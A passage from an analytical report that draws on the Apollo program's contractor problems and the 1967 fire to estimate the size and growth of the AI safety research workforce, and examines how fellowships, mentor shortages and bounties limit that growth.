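Phillips's superior, George Mueller, sent a harsher letter the same day. One test version of the rocket stage had left the factory with about 21,000 hours of work still to do. By December that had grown to more than 50,000 hours, about a year's work for 25 people. Mueller could not understand how a company of proven competence had spent four and a half years and over half a billion dollars without firing a stage with its flight systems working.

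These complaints came from NASA, the customer, which had reasons to blame its contractor for delays. Phillips had also chosen reviewers who already knew the two programs, so they were well informed but not independent. Still, the missed dates and unfinished hardware were facts. The company's president, Lee Atwood, later told senators that he had put great emphasis on the review and formed a group of top executives to act on it.

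### The fire

On January 27, 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing in a command module at Cape Canaveral for the first Apollo flight with a crew. The cabin was full of pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure. A fire broke out and spread within seconds. Pressure from the fire held the inward-opening hatch shut, and all three men died from breathing toxic gases. Rescuers took about five minutes to open the hatches.

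NASA immediately set up the Apollo 204 Review Board under Floyd Thompson, the director of its Langley research center. Six of the eight members came from NASA, and Representative Donald Rumsfeld objected that the agency was investigating itself. Even so, the Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* called the test conditions "extremely hazardous." The fire most likely started with an electrical arc near the floor, but the Board never conclusively identified the source of ignition.

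The Board found faults in design, workmanship and management. The cabin contained a lot of flammable material near possible sources of sparks. The coolant was flammable and corrosive, and it often leaked at soldered joints. The Board criticized how the wiring was designed, manufactured, installed and repaired. Nobody had tested how well a complete spacecraft withstood vibration. When the company delivered the module, 113 significant engineering changes had not been made, and engineers ordered 623 more afterward. The Board could not establish how many jobs were unfinished at delivery. Technicians taking the module apart after the fire found a wrench socket left inside.

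None of the organizations involved had classified the test as dangerous, so no fire or medical team was standing by. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) called this a failure by hundreds of highly trained people, including the astronauts. NASA had even paid for research on fires in pure oxygen. The senators thought years of safe tests and flights with pure oxygen in the Mercury and Gemini programs had made everyone overconfident.

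The Board gave only one paragraph to how these conditions had come about, concluding that the Apollo team had been so absorbed in the difficult problems of space travel that it neglected mundane ones. In a 2006 NASA history volume, Alexander Brown argues that the accident exposed a gap between the engineers who designed and managed the spacecraft and the technicians who built it. This fits what Phillips had seen a year before the accident in the factory, where late and faulty drawings made careful work difficult.

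NASA officials told the Senate that the problems Phillips found had not contributed to the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy replied that the module that burned had been on the production line during Phillips's visit, and that some of his conclusions resembled the Board's. They did not say that the problems had caused the fire. They were right not to, because without a known ignition source nobody can trace the fire to a particular fault, let alone to the worker or manager responsible for it.

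Thomas Baron, a quality inspector at North American, gave Congress a long report on bad workmanship and misconduct there. According to Brown, much of it turned out to be personal grievances and unproven stories. It would be the most direct testimony about the company's workers if it were reliable, but it adds little to the Board's physical evidence.

### Recovery

NASA's most important change was to restrict which flammable materials could go in the cabin and where. The company designed a quick-opening hatch that swung outward. Engineers modified the cabin so it could hold air instead of pure oxygen on the launch pad, and later adopted a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen for launches. NASA created a flight safety office independent of the managers running the flights, and required emergency training for launch crews. It also froze the design of the new version of the command module to stop the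 constant changes that had caused problems with the old one.

Joseph Shea, who managed the spacecraft program for NASA, and Harrison Storms, who ran North American's space division, both lost their posts. By May 1967 NASA's estimate of Apollo's total cost had risen by $472 million, or about 2 percent, mostly because launches would be spread over a longer period.

The Saturn V had several faults on its second uncrewed flight, in April 1968. Two of the five engines on North American's second stage shut down early. One had failed, and crossed wires sent the shutdown signal meant for it to a healthy engine. The third stage then failed to restart in orbit. Engineers found and corrected the faults, and the next Saturn V carried three men around the Moon that December.

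The first Apollo crew flew in October 1968, 20 months after the date planned for Grissom's flight. NASA launched 11 Apollo crews by the end of 1972. Six of them landed on the Moon, and all 11 came home. Apollo 13 abandoned its landing in April 1970 after an oxygen tank exploded. The tank's heater switches were made for 28 volts, but the ground equipment supplied 65. NASA, North American and the subcontractor that made the tank had all failed to notice. So the reforms that followed the fire did not end the failures of communication between organizations.

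This is an impressive record, but 11 flights are too few to show that Apollo was safe. Even if each flight had a one-in-ten chance of killing its crew, there would still be about a 31 percent chance (0.9^11) that all 11 crews would return.

### New staff, deadlines or managers?

Apollo's problems came when rapid hiring might be expected to do damage, since Phillips's team arrived at North American only five months after contractors' employment peaked. Newcomers may well have done some of the bad soldering and wiring. But Phillips's summary and the Board's findings include no comparison of new and experienced employees' work, and no record of how long the people who made the faulty parts had worked there.

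Hiring alone also does not seem to have caused the trouble. NASA's other contractors grew during the same boom, yet Senator Walter Mondale called Phillips's notes the most fundamental official criticism ever made of a major NASA program, which suggests that North American's case was unusual. Mueller regretted not pressing harder to move the rocket stage to the company's Los Angeles division, evidently because he thought other people in the same firm, under different managers, might do better.

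Bad management and rapid hiring are hard to separate, though. Phillips described too many layers of management, duplicated functions and people doing unnecessary work. A company could easily end up like this by hiring people faster than it decided what they should do. It seems most plausible that the surge did its damage mainly through poor organization and that the recruits themselves may have been capable, but the evidence doesn't prove it.

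It is easier to find signs of schedule pressure than to show that it caused the fire. NASA accepted the spacecraft before work on it was finished, and 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure came out the evening before the fire. The Board concluded that those revisions did not contribute to the accident. The Senate committee put safety first but thought that such a large program needed a target date to stay efficient. Brooke and Percy wanted NASA to treat the date as an incentive that it could give up if necessary.

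The fatal misjudgment about oxygen is the hardest to blame on newcomers, because it rested on long experience. NASA also lost the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, when it was no longer expanding as it had in the 1960s. In the same NASA history volume, the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes both losses to engineers and managers gradually accepting known faults as normal after they recurred without disaster. An established workforce may be more prone to this than a new one, since it has more past successes to rely on.

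### The programs people study

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are famous partly because they succeeded, which makes them a biased sample. If we study only crash programs that worked, rapid hiring will always look compatible with good results, even if it ruined many other programs. To estimate the risk that it ruins a program, we would need a list of all crash programs, including the failures, with comparable data on how fast each grew.

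Money, talent and a government's determination don't guarantee success. The United States spent about 15 years and $1 billion on a nuclear-powered airplane that never flew, and Kennedy canceled it two months before he proposed the Moon landing. The Soviet Union built a giant rocket, the N1, to send cosmonauts to the Moon, but all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972 failed. Neither case shows that hiring too quickly caused the failure.

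The American programs could survive so much faulty work partly because they could find faults through tests and inspections. To save time and money, Soviet engineers never fired the N1's complete first stage, with all 30 engines, on a test stand before launch. NASA did fire complete stages on the ground, and so discovered many of North American's mistakes before they could kill anyone. Los Alamos could measure stray neutrons and explode a test device in the desert, and inspectors could open a magnet and find rust.

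Such tests catch errors no matter who makes them, so an organization can use less experienced people with less risk. But somebody has to think of the right test and recognize the danger in it. The Apollo fire broke out during a test of whether the spacecraft could run on its own power, and nobody was checking whether the cabin would burn.

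## How many alignment researchers are there, and how fast is the number growing?

AI safety is a tiny field next to the Manhattan Project or Apollo. In September 2025 it had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy research and advocacy. Three years earlier it had about 400, with 300 in technical work and 100 in non-technical work. These numbers come from one person's list of organizations, and there doesn't seem to be a newer count of the whole field.

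### A list of 70 organizations

The list includes 70 organizations doing technical AI safety work, of which 67 were still active. They were found by searching the web, partly with an AI research tool. The number of people working full time at each is an educated guess based on its team page, LinkedIn and its recent research. The guesses for the active organizations add up to 604.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is the largest entry, with 50 people. More than half of the active organizations have five people or fewer, and several have only one researcher. The field has no group comparable to von Braun's rocket group, which brought more than 4,000 people to NASA at once.

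Alignment research is only part of what these people do. About 100 work at three organizations that evaluate models, where some of the work is on misuse by people, and about 20 are at groups working on AI security. Only about a dozen are in groups listed as theoretical. Other groups may do some theory, but very few people seem to work full time on the conceptual questions that van Merwijk thought would be hardest to divide up.

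Readers of the count found both overcounts and undercounts. One organization was listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. In the non-technical count, an employee of a Cambridge research center thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the risks in question.

The omissions are probably larger. A university researcher pointed out that many academics work on safety outside AI safety organizations, and that the list had few Chinese institutes. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the estimates for earlier years, as the compiler discovered people who had already been working in the field. This reader suggested that if that happens again, the true number could be 50 to 100 percent higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff in 2025.

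### Safety staff at the labs

Estimates differ most for the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. The list gives Anthropic 40 safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, a total of 85. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated the industry's safety staff and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts the estimate at about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees.

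Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at around 200 and xAI's at two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. OpenAI's figure is thirteen times the one on the 2025 list. Hiring can't plausibly explain a gap that large in six months, so the two sources must be counting different jobs. The list includes only teams that do technical safety research full time. Olson's total may also include people who write policy or deal with abusive users, but the summary doesn't define a safety role. As counts of alignment researchers, 85 is probably too low and 373 too high.

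The list also seems to undercount government researchers. UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, twice the number on the list.

According to a former researcher cited in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) had left by August 2024. Some of them may have continued the same work elsewhere, and a lab's new hires may have come from other safety groups, so one lab's departures and hires don't measure how the whole field is changing in size.

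### A range for late 2026

Between 800 and 3,000 people probably work in technical AI safety at the end of 2026. The low figure is a projection from the 604 people on the 2025 list, on the assumption that the field has kept growing at 21 to 26 percent a year. It covers full-time staff at recognized safety organizations, with a narrow definition of safety work at the labs.

Using Olson's total for the labs and the British institute's own figure raises the estimate to about 1,100. This is probably the best single estimate of full-time technical staff, although it includes some lab employees who don't do research.

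The high figure, which also includes academics and people who do safety research as part of another job, is much less certain. The careers organization 80,000 Hours has estimated that "several thousand people" work on major risks from AI, according to the EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*. That estimate is not limited to technical work, so the high figure of 3,000 is generous. Both ends of the range must be lower for alignment research in the strict sense.

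### How fast is the field growing?

The usual figure for growth in technical AI safety is 21 percent a year, but it rests on a questionable assumption. The 2025 list behind it had no staff numbers for earlier years, so every organization is counted at its present size from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, its first year. The figure therefore mostly reflects when organizations were founded and misses any growth inside them.

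This overstates the size of the early field. The calculation gives about 50 people in 2015, but a reader who was around at the time would have guessed 30 at most, and the compiler agreed that 50 was too high. If the field started smaller, it must have grown faster since then than the calculation implies.

Comparing the 2022 and 2025 counts avoids this problem and gives growth of 26 percent a year, from 300 people to 600. However, the 2022 count missed some organizations, and finding them later looks the same as growth. The organizations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 now have about 400 people. Starting from 400, growth would be only 15 percent a year, which is presumably too low because some of those organizations have expanded. About 21 percent is a reasonable middle estimate, though the method behind it is weak.

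### The fellowships

The field seems to be growing far too slowly for the number of people entering it. Most newcomers now arrive through fellowships, funded programs lasting weeks or months in which they do research under an experienced mentor. One estimate from spring 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete technical research fellowships that year, about twice the number of full-time technical staff in the field.

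The best-known program is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). It lasts 12 weeks in Berkeley and London and pays $1,250 a week, plus $2,000 a week for computing, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Some fellows stay for another 6 to 12 months. LASR Labs, in London, puts small teams through a 13-week project that should end in a publication. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley lasts five months and pays $8,400 a month.

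These programs reject most applicants, partly because experienced mentors are scarce. MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3 percent in the summer of 2025. Many fellowships now accept fewer than 3 percent. The figures from cleverhack are a little higher, at 3 to 10 percent for selective full-time programs and nearly 20 percent for part-time remote ones. The Anthropic Fellows Program accepted about 1.6 percent of more than 2,000 applicants, which implies a few dozen places.

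Little information exists about what fellows do next. MATS says that 80 percent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and that 10 percent founded organizations in the field. A tally covering several programs also came to about 80 percent, but its author warned that it might be unreliable. MATS is unusually prestigious, so its alumni probably find jobs more easily than most. A smaller share of participants in short or remote programs may well stay in the field.

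Growth of 21 percent on a base of 600 to 1,100 is a net gain of about 130 to 230 people in one year, far fewer than the 1,600 who would join if 80 percent of 2,000 graduates took full-time technical jobs. Nobody has repeated the count, so faster growth in 2026 could explain part of this gap, but most of it probably comes from what the graduation figures measure.

Some fellows are counted more than once because they attend several programs. ARENA, a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London, teaches engineers the skills they need to get into research programs. Someone who attends ARENA, then LASR Labs, then MATS may be counted as a graduate two or three times before becoming one researcher. Other fellows are students who go back to their degrees, or researchers who already work in the field. "Working on AI safety" can also mean another fellowship, a grant for independent research or a job in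 policy, and a list of technical organizations would leave out most of these people.

Training can send people into capabilities research. Someone who helped recruit for an alignment nonprofit at workshops between 2018 and 2020 recalled that the workshops' most obvious effect on any participant was to lead one to leave an unrelated job and work on capabilities at OpenAI. The recruiter still thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm. This is a single case, but alignment and capabilities employers both want the skill involved, and the labs have far more jobs outside safety than in it.

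So the fellowships are better evidence of interest than of growth. At an acceptance rate of 10 percent, 2,000 places would mean 20,000 applications, and acceptance rates are often lower. Many people apply to several programs, so there are fewer applicants than applications, but very likely still thousands.

### The same growth at NASA's pace

The AI safety workforce is growing almost as fast as NASA's own staff did in the early 1960s, but much more slowly than the workforce of NASA's contractors did. The closest comparison for a research field is the combined number of scientists and engineers at NASA and its contractors, which grew by about 43 percent a year.

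Small differences in the annual rate become large ones over a decade. If a field starts with *N* people and grows at a rate *g* each year, the time it takes to reach 10,000 is

*t* = ln(10,000/*N*) / ln(1 + *g*).

The Manhattan Project's laboratory and research staff numbered about 10,000, including soldiers with technical training. The table shows how long technical AI safety would take to reach that size from the 600 people counted in 2025, and from 3,000, the most generous estimate for late 2026.

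| Pace | Growth per year | Years from 600 | Years from 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, current trend | 21% | 14.8 | 6.3 |
| NASA's own staff, 1960–66 | 23% | 13.4 | 5.7 |
| Scientists and engineers at NASA and its contractors, 1960–66 | 43% | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| NASA's contractors, 1960–65 | 60% | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Scientists and engineers in the Space Task Group and its successor, 1958–63 | 124% | 3.5 | 1.5 |

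If the field had 600 researchers in September 2025, it would reach 10,000 in 2040 on its current trend, or in 2031 at the contractors' pace. The forecast depends almost as much on the starting number as on the growth rate, so a better count of current researchers would change it by years.

The Space Task Group's growth rate is the least useful of these precedents because a burst of hiring in its first two months inflates it. At the group's later average of about 62 percent a year, growing from 600 people to 10,000 would take nearly six years. The Manhattan Project's contractor workforce started from almost nothing, so an annual growth rate for it would mean very little.

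A constant growth rate also becomes harder to maintain as the field grows. At 60 percent a year, a field of 600 has to add 360 people in the first year and nearly 3,800 in the sixth, besides replacing anyone who leaves. The 2026 fellowships could supply the first year's recruits several times over, if the graduates were ready for the jobs and the jobs existed. At their present size, the programs would be too small by the sixth year.

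AI companies have grown at these speeds. The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770 later that year. Both had raised billions of dollars and were hiring for many jobs besides research. Still, their growth suggests that people with AI skills can be hired quickly. Safety research has grown more slowly than the companies that do much of it.

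### How many people have related skills?

A surge in alignment research would have to draw on people who already know machine learning, as NASA drew on the aerospace industry. CSET, a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, estimates that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026. The estimate covers people who design, train, fine-tune, scale and deploy AI systems, and excludes those who only use AI tools in other jobs.

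Ten thousand alignment researchers would be about 2 percent of that workforce. CSET found that employers advertised 331,445 AI development jobs in the United States in 2025. A program that hired a few thousand of these workers a year would therefore be a minor competitor. But many of them build products with existing methods, and may never have chosen a research question or designed an experiment to answer it.

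The number of authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, is a better measure of how many people already do research. In September 2026 the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* reported that the 2025 conference had accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. A field of 10,000 would equal almost 40 percent of that number. If alignment research employed 15 percent of these authors, roughly the share of American research scientists and engineers that NASA's programs employed in 1966, it would have about 3,900 people.

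One country's recruiters could not reach all of those authors. The Carnegie Endowment found that 41 percent of the researchers in its sample worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. If 34 percent of all the authors work in the United States, that is about 8,700 people, and 15 percent of them would be 1,300. A program limited to the United States would soon have to look beyond them. An international program would have a much larger pool, but would need to recruit from both sides of a political rivalry.

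The conference figure may leave out good researchers who publish elsewhere or not at all, but it includes some authors who contributed little to a paper and others who already work on safety. Many of the fellowships also do not require a doctorate or earlier publications in machine learning. The number of people who could learn to do alignment research is therefore probably well above 25,000 worldwide and well below the half-million who build AI systems in the United States.

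## What limits how many newcomers alignment research can absorb?

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI safety organizations. It found that a shortage of senior people to supervise newcomers was a major obstacle to hiring at technical organizations. A lack of interest can't explain why the field grows by only about a fifth each year, because thousands of people apply to the fellowships and people with related skills far outnumber today's alignment researchers.

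### A shortage of supervisors

A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, even when there is money to hire more. Organizations therefore look for people who need almost no supervision, usually experienced researchers who can plan their own work, and this rules out most newcomers. A hiring mistake wastes a supervisor's time as well as a salary.

To avoid such mistakes, employers relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a colleague whose judgment they trusted. They learned less from credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant." Fellowships matter to employers partly because a mentor who has watched someone work for months can vouch for them.

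In a survey of MATS alumni (MATS, 2026), 32 credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with providing a mentor's reference. Alumni chose whether to answer, so the survey probably overrepresents people who did well.

A few large organizations had enough supervisors to take on more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them. Frontier labs also have jobs putting safety methods into their products, but they mostly fill these with their own engineers. The work takes years of software experience, and nobody can learn it outside the labs.

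The study has weaknesses. MATS chose which organizations to interview and summarized its impressions without reporting how many people gave each answer. It also trains junior researchers and used the report to ask for donations. But a training program has little reason to exaggerate how hard junior researchers are to employ.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave a similar account in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. Hiring managers told him they had money and work but couldn't find people who met their standards. Once an organization reaches a certain size, he said, it has to ask whether each new person is worth the extra management. Some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and one on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Nobody can closely supervise 18 researchers, so teams like these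 need recruits who can soon lead others.

### What makes a researcher qualified?

The employers mostly wanted what MATS calls "iterators," researchers who can quickly run experiments within an established line of work. They also wanted research taste, which MATS considers perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach.

*Research Taste Exercises* explains that research taste develops slowly because it often takes months to find out whether an idea was good, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. A mentor can speed this up by judging ideas before anyone tests them, and *My research process* advises newcomers to predict their mentor's answer before hearing it, so that they learn more from it. It also warns that taste often transfers poorly from other fields. If so, a senior researcher from elsewhere in machine learning could perhaps run experiments immediately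 but might need time to learn which ones are worth running.

A three-month fellowship leaves room for one project, which the mentor may have chosen. Employers told MATS that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. About 75 percent of MATS fellows continue for at least another six months, according to Kidd, which gives employers more evidence. Other employers wanted four-week trials purely for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research from each candidate.

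Applications are a poor guide to which newcomers will need little supervision. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compared applications from three groups of fellows with the ratings their mentors later gave them. Education, test scores and reviewers' assessments accounted for 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings. Each group had only 55 to 67 fellows, so some of this modest relationship may be due to chance.

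A standard coding test did worse. MATS (2026) found that scores predicted admission fairly well, with the admitted applicant outscoring the rejected one in 70 to 78 percent of random pairs. Among those admitted, however, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings. This may be partly because most fellows had good scores, leaving few weak programmers for comparison.

MATS also tried to test research taste directly by asking applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026) covers 393 people who took the test. Mentors wanted 47 percent of those whose answers exceeded expectations and 12 percent of those whose answers fell below them. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the test results partly match mentors' choices. The fellows had not yet done the work that would show whether the test or the mentors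 were right.

Even the references that employers trust may be less informative than employers think. In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026), 32 fellows with a reference from an AI safety organization received an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, against 7.31 for 54 fellows without one. Knowing whether a fellow had such a reference did not improve predictions based on reviewers' scores. Having connections in the field is therefore weak evidence of ability, but a detailed recommendation from a trusted colleague could still be valuable, since the analysis recorded who wrote each reference but not its contents.

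### How fast could the number of supervisors grow?

If supervision is the limit, growth depends on how quickly newcomers become supervisors themselves. Suppose that each supervisor trains *k* future supervisors a year, and that each of them is ready after *T* years. The number of supervisors in year *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = *S*(*t* − 1) + *k* · *S*(*t* − *T*).

The first term is last year's supervisors, and the second is the people who began training *T* years ago and have just finished. If the total grows by a constant factor *x* each year, this becomes

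*x*^*T* = *x*^(*T* − 1) + *k*.

| New supervisors per supervisor each year (*k*) | Years to train them (*T*) | Growth per year | Years from 100 supervisors to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 30% | 8.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 47% | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 200% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 70% | 4.4 |

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured *k* or *T* for alignment research. The model also leaves out departures, which would slow growth. A mentor who takes two fellows twice a year trains four people a year, so *k* would be 1 if one in four of them eventually became a supervisor.

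In the model, if training takes three years, growth of 21 percent a year requires a *k* of about 0.3, which means each supervisor produces a new one about every three years. To match the 43 percent a year at which scientists and engineers joined NASA's programs, the field would need a *k* of about 0.9, nearly three times as high.

The times in the table assume that some trainees are already partway through their training. If 100 supervisors started training people from scratch, with *k* at 1 and *T* at 3, nobody would be ready for three years and the total would not pass 1,000 until the eighth year.

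Individual organizations can grow much faster than this. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, was doubling. But organizations can hire supervisors away from other safety groups, which doesn't help the field grow. The field can grow faster than the model's rate only by bringing in outsiders who can supervise now or will soon be able to.

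Very fast growth would also leave most people learning from near-beginners. With growth of 100 percent a year, half of all supervisors would be in their first year in the role, and with 47 percent, about a third would be.

People who know MATS disagree about whether its expansion has already lowered standards. One critic said that by the end of recent programs, half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd replied that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently risen. The later analysis by MATS shows neither a decline nor a rise in mentors' ratings, which averaged between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four successive groups. These ratings might miss the problem the critic described, because AI safety knowledge is only one of the four things they cover.

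### More mentors than places

The shortage of supervisors seems inconsistent with the number of people who want to mentor at MATS. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for about 223 fellows in total, while MATS had planned for 80. Twelve advisers from across the field rated the applicants out of 10. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7, plus some who scored between 5 and 7 and would add variety. This left it with 38 mentors and 77 fellows. MATS accepted all mentor applicants in the summer of 2022, but 27 percent for the winter of 2026.

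So a lack of volunteers did not keep MATS small. It set the cutoff scores partly to get good mentors and partly to fit the number of places, which suggests that both quality and the program's capacity limited it. The best mentors also had limited time. Some accepted fewer fellows than MATS offered them, and MATS couldn't fully make up the difference from its waiting list.

MATS has since expanded. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and the organization has moved to three programs a year, with the first autumn program lasting ten weeks (MATS, 2026). But mentoring one or two people for a few months, while MATS provides housing and support staff, is a much smaller commitment than employing them. The field could have plenty of willing mentors and still be short of people who can employ newcomers.

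### Managers, operations staff and founders

Fellowships can get more from each mentor by giving some of the work to a research manager. *About my job* describes the role at MATS, which includes giving feedback on research plans and experiments, reviewing papers, coaching fellows on their careers and sorting out practical problems. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* says a manager at a typical fellowship might look after five groups, each with one mentor and three or four newcomers, for a total of 15 to 20 newcomers.

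These managers are scarce. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* says this is partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. It argues that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well without being great researchers. Its list of shortages draws on a conversation with Kidd, so it is not independent of what MATS says, although 80,000 Hours adds that other leaders in the field agree.

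Research managers could let a mentor take on four fellows instead of two. Whether this would also double the number of future supervisors depends on how much of the mentor's judgment the managers can pass on. A good manager can keep a project on schedule but may not notice that its research question isn't worth answering.

Organizations also need people to run them. An account from spring 2026 claimed that research vacancies often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research vacancies attracted hundreds of applicants, of whom often no more than five met the basic requirements. It counted about seven fellowships for people outside research, with around 300 places that year. The account accompanied the launch of another such fellowship, so its writers had a reason to stress the need. But a leader at one small research organization had filled its operations job through a referral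 and didn't consider hiring a major problem.

A shortage of grantmaking staff can also limit funding. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people worldwide work on AI safety grants, and they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some grantmakers have said they miss good opportunities because they lack time to assess them.

New organizations could create more jobs, and both Kidd and 80,000 Hours want more people to found them. MATS added a track for founders in autumn 2026. Experienced researchers are more cautious, because a founder has to decide what is worth doing, usually without a mentor and with little clear feedback. The best-qualified founders are therefore likely to be people who could instead supervise newcomers at an existing organization.

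### Experienced people who can't get in

Professionals from other fields are the obvious candidates for many of these jobs, but they often struggle to get in. In interviews from 2026, 18 people with an average of 15 years' experience described trying to move into AI safety from fields such as government, law and technology. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven eventually could no longer justify continuing, and five put their energy into their own projects.

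Many of the interviewees had come forward after an earlier article about the same problem, so people with bad experiences were probably more likely to take part. Employers had difficulties too. One received 670 applications for a single post, and some candidates with impressive résumés did badly in trial work. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, their applications take 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work.

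One limit is that AI safety employers and experienced candidates from other fields judge experience differently. Employers may not know what a senior post in a government agency or a consulting firm involves. Some instead look for signs that a candidate belongs to their community, such as attending its events or knowing its vocabulary. One person with more than 20 years in public health heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety.

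Employers who hire outsiders sometimes do well. One organization hired a senior professional with no background in AI safety, who learned enough about the subject within weeks and made the organization much more efficient. Several people in earlier interviews argued that an experienced manager can learn about AI safety far more quickly than a newcomer can learn to manage. They disagreed about whether research managers need to know the research well. For researchers, experience in another field is a less reliable substitute for experience in AI safety, because research taste may transfer poorly between fields.

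### Paying for results instead

In late 2025 a researcher who was about to join MATS proposed a way to reduce the need for mentors. Experts would post open questions on a public website, and funders would offer a reward to anyone who answered one. The limit would then be funding rather than mentors' time. Open-source software and cybersecurity already use such bounties, and some companies hire the people who win them. Newcomers could also see from the bounties which questions experts consider important, which they would otherwise learn from a mentor.

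An experienced MATS mentor doubted that bounties would save much time, since experts would have to judge the answers. Questions that are both important and precise enough for a bounty are also hard to write. He expected an hour spent mentoring at MATS to produce more research than an hour spent setting and judging bounties.

The proposal had anticipated the problem of judging and suggested a betting market on whether a paper answering the question would receive a certain number of citations. The funder would bet against this, and the researchers would bet on it shortly before publishing, so they would collect the funder's money if their paper was cited enough. One reader objected that citations take a long time to arrive and favor people with academic connections. Another said he couldn't afford to work unpaid for nine months for a likely £60,000, because he would be broke if he failed. He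 would still need someone to assess him and give him a grant first.

Bounties probably work best where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A programmer can check a bug fix by running the software. Some alignment questions can be tested in a similar way, such as whether a method detects a flaw that someone deliberately put into a model. But deciding whether a new theory of deception in AI systems is good takes the same scarce judgment as mentoring.

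### Supervisors in the 1940s and 1960s

The Manhattan Project and Apollo started with many more people who could supervise newcomers than alignment research has. The Manhattan Project had senior physicists already working on fission and DuPont's experienced engineers, and Apollo had von Braun's rocket group, which came to NASA with its own supervisors.

NASA's recruits also needed less teaching, since most of the scientists and engineers it hired already had jobs. By Kidd's figures, the median MATS fellow is 27, about 15 percent of fellows have doctorates, and 20 percent have not finished a bachelor's degree.

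The calutron operators at Oak Ridge were beginners too, but they could see from their meters whether they were doing well. A new alignment researcher may need a supervisor to judge whether an experiment was worth doing.

A field saves a lot of time by starting with many capable supervisors. If each supervisor takes on one trainee a year, and trainees become supervisors after three years, a field that starts with 1,000 supervisors is six years ahead of one that starts with 100. That is about twice as long as the Army took to build the bomb. But numbers alone are not enough, since North American Aviation had many layers of managers and still had trouble with Apollo.

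## Would ten times as many alignment researchers make ten times the progress?

Ten times as many alignment researchers would probably make less than ten times the progress. In a field that can divide its work well, they might make three to six times the progress. These figures come from other kinds of work, because nobody has measured how progress in alignment depends on the number of researchers. Alignment research includes many experiments that people can divide among themselves, but also conceptual questions, where extra people could help much less.

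### The argument against a large gain

One influential alignment researcher has argued that people in the field don't "stack," meaning that four times as many highly skilled researchers would not come close to finishing the job in a quarter of the time. The researcher had tried several ways to get people who could lead research to pursue one direction together, and none had worked.

According to this argument, the range of possible approaches is enormous, few people have an intuition that might lead to a solution, and most people can't make progress without one. Those who have one nearly always pursue their own direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known thinkers, had research programs that did not speed each other up, and a third original thinker would not have sped up either of them. Assistants and the occasional colleague who sees the problem in the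 same way can help, but perhaps only enough to double a leader's pace. Each approach also has steps that must be done in sequence, so if every approach would succeed after 30 years, starting more of them would not produce a solution sooner.

The researcher admitted that the 30-year example was crude, and readers found its weakness, which is that it assumes every approach takes the same amount of time. If some approaches would succeed sooner than others, and nobody knows which, then trying more of them makes the first success come sooner. The table compares three assumptions about how long approaches take, each with an average of 30 years for a single approach.

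| Time each approach needs | One approach | Ten approaches | A hundred approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 10 years, plus a random wait averaging 20 | 30 years | 12 years | 10.2 years |
| A random wait averaging 30 years | 30 years | 3 years | 0.3 years |

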